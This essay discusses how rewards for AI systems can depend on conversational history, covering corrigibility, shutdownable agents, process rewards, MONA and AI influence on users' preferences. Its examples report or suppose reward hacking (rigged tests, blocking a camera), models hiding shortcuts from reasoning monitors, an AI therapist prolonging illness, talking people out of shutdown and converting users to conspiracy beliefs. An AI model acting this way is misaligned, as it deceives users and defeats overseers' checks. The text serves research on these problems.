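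The shop could have a mild version of this problem. Suppose raters prefer conversations in which the assistant asks before booking, and the model learns a step reward of 1 for each request for confirmation. An assistant that asks five times would then earn five points. But the request is only a means of getting the customer's consent, even if that consent matters in itself. One bit of memory would let the reward count only the first request, and the model would learn from comparisons between conversations with one request and conversations with five that raters don't want the extra requests.

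### What a transcript leaves out

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots usually give one score to a whole response, often taking into account the conversation before it, rather than adding up scores for individual steps. Knox and colleagues describe the best-known systems as using segments of length one, because the entire response counts as a single action. Since the transcript records every message, the score can depend on the path recorded in the text, and can be lower for an assistant that ignored the customer's answer.

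A single score also makes it harder for a system to gain extra reward by repeating a promising step, at least within one response. But raters still predict outcomes. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice has to guess which would help the patient, and the score reflects that guess.

In a game, researchers can compare complete paths to avoid guessing whether people choose by regret or by partial return. The two predict the same choices if both paths start in the same state, run until the game is over and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of complete paths, even though they make it harder for the model to work out which steps deserve credit. Conversations with people don't have a clear end like a game's, because the advice takes effect after the last message.

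Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and tries to delay acting on it, first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. Suppose a developer fits a reward to raters' choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Raters have good reason to favour transcripts in which a patient manages a short delay, since it is a step towards recovery. But a cured patient stops coming, which ends the AI therapist's reward, so it could get more by encouraging one-minute delays indefinitely. This incentive exists only if the reward adds up over sessions, so a system trained to maximise the score of each response separately wouldn't have it.

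Even without that incentive, the reward model can't detect whether the patient recovers. Suppose two patients exchange identical messages with the AI therapist. Both report that they have stopped washing their hands compulsively, but one is lying. A reward based only on the text gives both patients the same score, and adding raters wouldn't help because they would read the same text.

A developer could ask for a report from the patient's family a month later and hold back part of the reward until it arrives. The developer could also estimate the hidden facts from what the system can observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies how errors in such estimates affect a reward learned from comparisons. If the estimate treats a patient's claim of recovery as strong evidence of recovery, the reward model will learn to reward the claim.

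## What are the costs of rewarding the path itself?

A reward that can depend on anything in a conversation can protect a customer's consent, but a reward of this kind also exists for any behaviour whatsoever. Rohin Shah, the first author of the paper about the robot and the vase, shows how to construct one in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any system, and suppose you know what it would do after every possible history h. Then define:

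U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system receives a reward of 1 at every step, and any system that acts differently receives less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, as does a program that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI system will leave no exploitable inconsistencies in its choices, so it will act as if it maximised some utility function, and that such systems are dangerous. Shah replies that the twitching robot also maximises a utility function, so maximising one doesn't by itself show that a system has goals, let alone dangerous ones.

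Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. He is wasting his money if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but he may instead be paying for the fun of making the waiter run back and forth. We can't call anything he does a mistake until we know whether his preference is about the final pizza or the whole evening.

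### Can every moral theory be about outcomes?

Moral philosophers have a similar recipe. Consequentialists think the right action is the one with the best outcome. Critics object that we should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. James Dreier suggested in 1993 that a consequentialist can count the broken promise as a bad consequence. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argues that any plausible theory can take this form. If he is right, telling people to bring about the best outcome doesn't rule out any plausible moral theory.

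Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, finds that the recipe has limits even if an outcome can be an entire possible world, including its history, and worlds can be ranked in any order. He requires only that the same ranking apply to every person and every choice.

Some familiar theories fail this test. On one theory, an option is permissible if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. When the options contain 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the threshold drops to 80 and both are permissible. No single ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second. On another theory, I may not violate a right even to stop you from violating two. I should then prefer a world in which you violate rights to one in which I do, and you should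 prefer the reverse.

A defender could let the ranking vary with the person choosing or the options on offer. Campbell Brown objects that there is then no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* holds that, if we can recast a theory this way, the more important question is whether we should.

### Ten states and twenty steps

Letting a learned reward depend on too much of the past also creates a practical problem, because the developer has more numbers to learn. Suppose a task has 10 possible states and lasts 20 steps. The table shows how many separate numbers the developer would have to learn for rewards that depend on different amounts of the past, assuming the numbers are unrelated to each other.

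| What the reward can depend on | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| The current state | 10 |
| The current state and one yes-or-no fact about the past | 20 |
| The current and previous states | 110 |
| The whole sequence of states | 10²⁰ |

A million comparisons involve at most two million sequences, or one in every 50 trillion. If each sequence could have its own unrelated score, we could infer nothing about the others from these comparisons. A neural network generalises because it gives similar scores to inputs that it represents in similar ways, but this means that its design, more than the raters, determines the scores of most paths.

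The remedy is to decide in advance which facts about the past may count. Shah's function copies the robot's behaviour, so it can never penalise the robot. A reward that also records whether the customer consented penalises every refund she didn't agree to, whichever assistant books it. That reward could be wrong about people's preferences, since raters may not mind such refunds. The more facts a developer allows, the fewer such testable predictions the developer can draw from the reward before collecting data.

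### Keeping people in control

Byrnes wants an AI that stays *corrigible*, meaning it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. It also shouldn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. He thinks an AI that cares only about the distant future can't have this property. If its goal were for humans to "ultimately wind up in control", it could take power from them now and return it much later. Byrnes would prefer the goal to be that humans "remain in control", which rules that plan out.

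In his sketch of a solution, the AI scores every plan twice. One score measures how well the plan achieves an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and the other measures how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI then combines the scores and picks the best plan.

One commenter doubts that this preference is different in kind, since it seems to require only that humans be in control at every future moment. If so, it doesn't need a path-dependent reward, meaning one that remembers earlier steps. Over ten years, a step reward of 1 for each year of human control gives 10 to a plan that never takes control away and 1 to a plan that returns it only in the final year. A score on the final state alone would be the same for both plans, so the example is strong evidence against judging only final outcomes.

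Another commenter thinks that being in control of an AI means it would switch off if you wanted it to, even if you never do, so control isn't a fact about what actually happens. An AI rewarded for switching off whenever someone presses the button, and staying on otherwise, could still earn the reward by talking people out of pressing it. Byrnes answers that a score for the whole history could also penalise manipulating people or disabling the switch. That would cover interference that an evaluator can recognise, but he agrees that the idea he has in mind involves what would have happened as well as what did.

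The two scores also need weights. Suppose a plan earns 1 point for every million paperclips and 100 points for keeping humans in control. A plan that makes 50 million paperclips under human control then scores 150, and one that makes 200 million without it scores 200. Raising the weight on control only raises the number of paperclips needed to outweigh it, unless the developer caps the paperclip score. A critic in the comments asks whether an AI that gives control enough weight to be safe would still be useful.

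The same critic wants Byrnes to write the preference down in mathematics for a toy world, because conflicts between its parts may stay hidden until someone does. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem in more concrete terms and failed to solve it. Byrnes replies that people act on vague ideas that extend over time, such as going to a football game, although nobody can formalise those either. He says he was only rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, and in the later exchange he says he is somewhat more sceptical of it than he used to be. The preference excludes a plan that a score based on the final outcome would allow, but nobody in the exchange shows how to build an AI that has it.

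A reward is easier to specify when it depends on a narrower fact about the past. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* uses a reward that shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen runs of the same length. The aim is for the agent to do its task well but have no preference about how soon someone switches it off. In a simplified example, the agent does two runs worth 1 each, but the second is worth only half if it is as long as the first. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.5, while one that chooses a short or long run at random earns 1.75 on average, because half the time the lengths differ and it earns 2.

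Taking turns would earn 2 every time, but the designers stop the agent from telling which run it is in. They deliberately hide the reward's memory from the agent, whereas a reward machine for consent works only if the agent can see the record.

### When the judge misreads a step

Choosing the right facts doesn't help much if the judge gets them wrong. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, study agents that operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. A click can be hard to judge when it happens, because its purpose may become clear only several steps later. Their AI judge therefore divides the finished path into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal, and scores each step in light of later ones.

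On a test where people had labelled important good and bad steps, this judge was right 81.3% of the time. The same model was right 73.7% of the time when it saw the path in fixed windows of five screenshots, and GPT-5 reached 77.7% at best. The judge did much worse on another test, where people had labelled every step. The human labellers agreed with only 31% of the errors it flagged, and it missed 43% of the errors they had marked.

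Even so, its scores improved training. Before training, a small model completed 22.6% of tasks in a web browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program. It completed 30.4% after training on final results, and 34.5% when the researchers added the step scores. With a rival step judge, it completed only 31.4%. Scripts checked the final state of the computer to decide whether a task was complete, so the agent couldn't have raised these figures just by getting high scores from the judge.

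The step scores may help despite their errors because they only supplement the result:

credit for a step = credit for the result + 0.5 × credit from the judge

A mistaken judge can still reverse whether training encourages or discourages a step. Suppose one of eight attempts at a task succeeds. Every step in the seven failures starts with a credit of about −0.4. If the judge scores one of those steps a standard deviation above average, it adds 0.5, which raises the credit to about 0.1, so training encourages the step. This is useful if the step was good and something else caused the failure, but harmful if the judge was wrong. Yang and colleagues prevent such reversals by using positive weights, but then a good step in a failed attempt always receives some blame.

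The final outcome matters more when the process signal is a poor guide, as Yang and colleagues' signal was when they trained on it alone. Their signal measures how much more likely a model would have been to take an action if it had seen advice drawn from successful attempts.

### Several good ways to do a task

Step scores can also favour one method when several would work. Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet sorted by date, and the developer gives points for opening the "Sort" menu. An agent that uses a keyboard shortcut misses those points, even though its solution is equally good. Shang and colleagues criticise fixed milestones for this reason. Their judge takes the subgoals from what the agent did and is instructed to accept any other route that meets the user's request.

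Advice from successful attempts carries a similar risk, because what worked in one attempt may not suit another. Yang and colleagues have a model check whether each piece of advice applies to an attempt before that attempt is scored. If no advice applies, every step in the attempt gets the same credit.

A flexible judge can still undervalue a step that matters in itself. Shang and colleagues give a completed step 1 if it is a milestone, 0.8 if it is useful and efficient, and 0.2 if it is redundant, then multiply this by a score for its subgoal. Suppose a shop used the same scale, and its assistant had already guessed correctly that a customer wanted a refund. Asking her first would not change the result, so the judge might call the question redundant and give it at most 0.2. The reward would then discourage the assistant from asking for consent, even though it scores each step. To avoid this,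 the developer has to tell the judge that the decision is the customer's, as well as asking it whether each step was useful.

### Changing the account instead of the conduct

Judges of a path often rely on what the system writes about its own steps. The judge used by Shang and colleagues divides a path into subgoals by reading the user's request and the agent's comments, without looking at the screenshots. Adding screenshots made it slightly less accurate, because similar-looking screens can belong to different subgoals. The researchers warn the judge that an agent's text doesn't prove that it carried out a step, but if the comments affect the score, training can still lead the agent to write comments that raise it.

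Suppose an assistant books refunds without asking in 20 of every 100 conversations, and admits this in its private reasoning in 15 of them. The developer penalises each admission, and after training only three of every 100 conversations contain one. The assistant may now book refunds without asking in only four conversations and admit it in three, or it may still do so in 20 and admit it in three. Both changes avoid the same number of penalties, and a developer who reads only the reasoning can't tell which one happened.

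*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model discussed shortcuts less often but failed to mention a larger share of the shortcuts it took.

The developer can instead base the penalty on records that the assistant doesn't write, such as the customer's messages and the time of the booking. The assistant then gains nothing by leaving the omission out of its reasoning, and a separate monitor can keep reading that reasoning for warning signs. Messages to the customer, however, are part of the assistant's conduct, so it is reasonable to penalise a false claim that a sale ends tonight, even if the assistant also learns to phrase its claims more carefully.

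This solution works less well for faults that depend on the assistant's reasons. The assistant's private reasoning is often the best evidence that a false claim was a lie, but a penalty would make that reasoning less trustworthy.

### Approving a step without paying for its results

A further way to reward steps is to have an overseer say in advance whether each one is a good idea, and to train the system on that approval without letting later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The overseer looks ahead, but the training does not:

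ordinary training: choose each step to raise its own reward and all later rewards

MONA: choose each step to raise its own reward and the overseer's approval of it

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that faulty code could pass. Under MONA, the reward for passing had no effect on how the model learned to write tests, so it had no incentive to make them easy. In another, a simulated agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and collect rewards for extra boxes, but with MONA it did not.

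An invented example shows why this can work even when the overseer doesn't notice the trick. Suppose the model can start in one of three ways:

| First step | Approval | Later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Write subtly rigged tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Try an unfamiliar method that really is better | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

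Here ordinary training adds the overseer's approval to the later reward, and the rigged tests still earn more in total. Under MONA the thorough tests earn more, even though the overseer rates the rigged ones almost as highly. MONA works here as long as the overseer doesn't prefer the rigged tests. It also removes one danger of mistaking means for ends, because the system gains nothing by setting itself up to return to a promising position later.

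In the last row of the table, the unfamiliar method would have produced better work, but MONA doesn't reward it because the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can perform worse than ordinary training when success depends on plans the overseer can't foresee. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that fools the overseer, such as a flattering answer that sounds right.

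How much performance a developer loses by relying on an overseer's approval depends on the task. The overseer of a shop's AI assistant can easily see that it should ask before booking a refund, so the developer loses little performance there. In chess, a strong move can look pointless for the next ten turns, and a program that made only the moves its overseer approved of would struggle to play better than the overseer.

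## If the path changes the person, whose verdict should count?

The people who rated clips of simulated robots for Christiano and colleagues were much the same afterwards. But an assistant that advises someone for months can change what that person believes, enjoys and wants, and so affect any rating the developer later asks them for.

### Two points of view in one life

Even a person whose wishes never change can judge her life from more than one point of view. Late in *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that people have an interest in doing well at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life as a whole. He compares this with financial well-being. If a promotion makes someone richer but ruins her health, we can set aside the financial verdict because it leaves too much out. The verdict of a single moment might seem partial in the same way, and the whole-life view might seem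 to correct it.

Velleman rejects this because people can't avoid living one moment at a time, whereas they can choose whether to look at their lives in terms of money. He thinks that what is good for a creature depends on the points of view it has, and a person has both the point of view of a single moment and that of a whole life. A cow, he assumes, can't think of itself as lasting through time, so he concludes that its good moments don't add up to anything. For a person, neither point of view reduces to the other, and the broader one doesn't automatically take priority.

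In his example of the two marriages, you give up on the first marriage, form new hopes, and see them come true. A daily survey of your well-being would never show the loss, though your life as a whole may be worse for it.

A survey on the last day wouldn't settle the matter either, because Velleman gives no moment precedence over the others.

### Turning Bob into a believer

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI system can change the person whose preferences it is meant to serve. They start from the usual set-up of states, actions and a rule for how actions change the state. They then add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function:

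R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a. An action can change θ as well as s, and two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes Bob a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob normally gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing them. Suppose Bob isn't a believer at the start and the system acts ten times:

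| Which Bob scores each step | Conspiracy theories every time | Left alone every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

If Bob's current preferences count, the system does best by converting him, which gets it one bad score and then good ones from the converted Bob. Converting him comes out ahead from the third step, when it totals 100 and not converting him totals 30. If his final preferences count, converting him comes out ahead after one step, because the converted Bob scores that step too.

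Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods, somewhat simplified, resemble these rules. A recommender system trained on clicks relies on the user's current preferences. Ratings that people give after reading a chatbot's whole answer are closer to final preferences, since the answer may already have persuaded or flattered them.

Adding up the scores to get 800 also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves, and that they also dispute adding up well-being over time. All eight rules in their paper still add up scores for steps.

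### Every rule fails someone

A system that follows Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer when the developer learns his reward, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest by chance.

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he dislikes it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences keeps him writing anyway, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

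When the score depends on Derek's final preferences, the assistant scores highest if it keeps him writing until the last step and then stops. His old ambition returns before the path is scored, so he approves of a period he disliked while living through it.

Some of the other rules rely on preferences that the system hasn't influenced, or stop it from planning ahead. A developer could use the preferences that the person would have had without the AI, but Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so the assistant would still push him to become one. A system that plans only one step ahead can't plan Bob's conversion, but it will serve clickbait that scores well now and loses the reader's trust later.

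The most cautious rule permits only behaviour that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no AI system at all. Carroll and colleagues relate it to a debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off, as Bob would once converted. Richard Pettigrew wants the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. The cautious rule extends Pettigrew's requirement to whole sequences of actions, and in Bob's case it requires the system to do nothing.

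But it requires the same for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to work out. If it does, she feels energised and wants it to nudge her again whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want to protect Bob and still let the trainer nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only this structure can do both.

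Adding memory doesn't solve this problem. If the state records θ, a single reward function can take it into account, but someone still has to decide which version of the person should supply the evaluation it returns.

### Knowing more but wanting the same thing

A later verdict does have one clear advantage, because by then the person may have found out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested how much this matters with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. In ordinary training, an evaluator compares conversations as soon as they end and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can then earn a better score by making the evaluator too optimistic.

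Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and showed the evaluator the outcome before asking for a verdict. Raising false hopes couldn't earn the chatbot a better verdict, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on its claims. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots and rate it after deciding whether to buy. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

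| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with lower positive values for more expensive suitable products. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

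The experiment shows that people judge better when they know the outcome, but it doesn't show that changed preferences deserve more weight. The researchers gave each shopper a requirement that stayed the same throughout, and their mathematical argument also assumes fixed preferences. Bob's preferences, however, could change. An evaluator who saw a simulation of him as a contented believer, and judged by that contentment, would reward the system for converting him.

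### What happens to people who keep using AI?

Recent studies have found changes in what regular users want, but it is often unclear whether they have learned something or come under an unwelcome influence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. In a separate question, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

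The researchers had randomly assigned the topics. Among people who talked about personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those assigned non-personal topics it barely changed (20.2% to 19.0%). So the topics, and not just the daily habit, affected what people chose.

Some of this looks like learning. In shorter experiments by the same team, people who had wanted to talk to a human but were assigned an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. But in the month-long trial, people tended to move towards AI when it more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. A system designed to create attachment would also do these things. These findings are correlational, and the study measured what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in daily life.

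An AI system can affect how people see it without having much information about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the models used personal information or details from earlier conversations. Repeated use contributed more than personalisation to changes in how close people felt to the AI and how competent and useful they thought it was.

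AI can also become more attractive because talking to people starts to feel worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect, and its evidence includes a three-week study with 12 sessions. Someone who now prefers a flattering AI to a friend may do so because talking to the friend has come to feel like more effort.

Regret is an unreliable warning sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations in which users adopted distorted beliefs that an AI assistant had validated and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or moving away. Most of these users kept expressing the belief and showed no regret. Others sent personal messages that the AI had written and later expressed regret to it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Asking users for a verdict afterwards would therefore reveal the problem with the messages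 but often miss the distorted beliefs. In both groups, the study could detect only regret that users expressed to the AI.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which follows users for a year, notes that long-term consequences may differ from the benefits and concerns people report early on. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals also shift over months as they get older and their circumstances change. To measure how much of a change the AI caused, a developer needs to compare people who used it with similar people who didn't.

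### How Alice changed her mind

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Suppose that in one version, her doctor has told her she can safely relax her diet. In another, the assistant has played down the risk of eating unhealthy food because it has learned that soothing her worries earns better ratings than encouraging her to eat well.

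Alice makes the same request in both versions and is equally pleased with the meal, so a judge cannot tell which version is true from her rating or a record of her current preferences. The versions differ in how she came to want the food, which is a fact about the path, as consent and deception are. The judge would therefore need a record of what the assistant told her over those months.

Checking that record for accuracy isn't enough, because the assistant could mislead Alice with reassuring facts that are all true. A change can also be welcome even if nobody gave the person a reason for it, as when exercise changes Diana's mood. It may matter more whether Diana had asked the trainer to push her when she was tired, as Alice once asked her assistant to refuse her. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one cognitive state to another,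 and suggest that allowing this might help identify which influence is legitimate.

Telling Alice why the assistant reassured her could also help. If she is angry, that is good evidence against what the assistant did. Approval is weaker evidence in its favor, because a thoroughly converted Bob might be grateful too.

Another approach is to keep the person's original aims but correct their beliefs. The doctor's news would then count in favour of the fast food, but the assistant's soothing would not. This is harder to apply to Derek. He may not be able to learn what a poet's life is like without living it, and by then he no longer has his original aim.

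*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an AI system by the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of looking for the right version of the person. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. An assistant that misled Alice about her health would probably fail, however pleased she was. The standards for Diana's trainer would be harder to agree on, because people disagree about how hard a good trainer should push a tired client.
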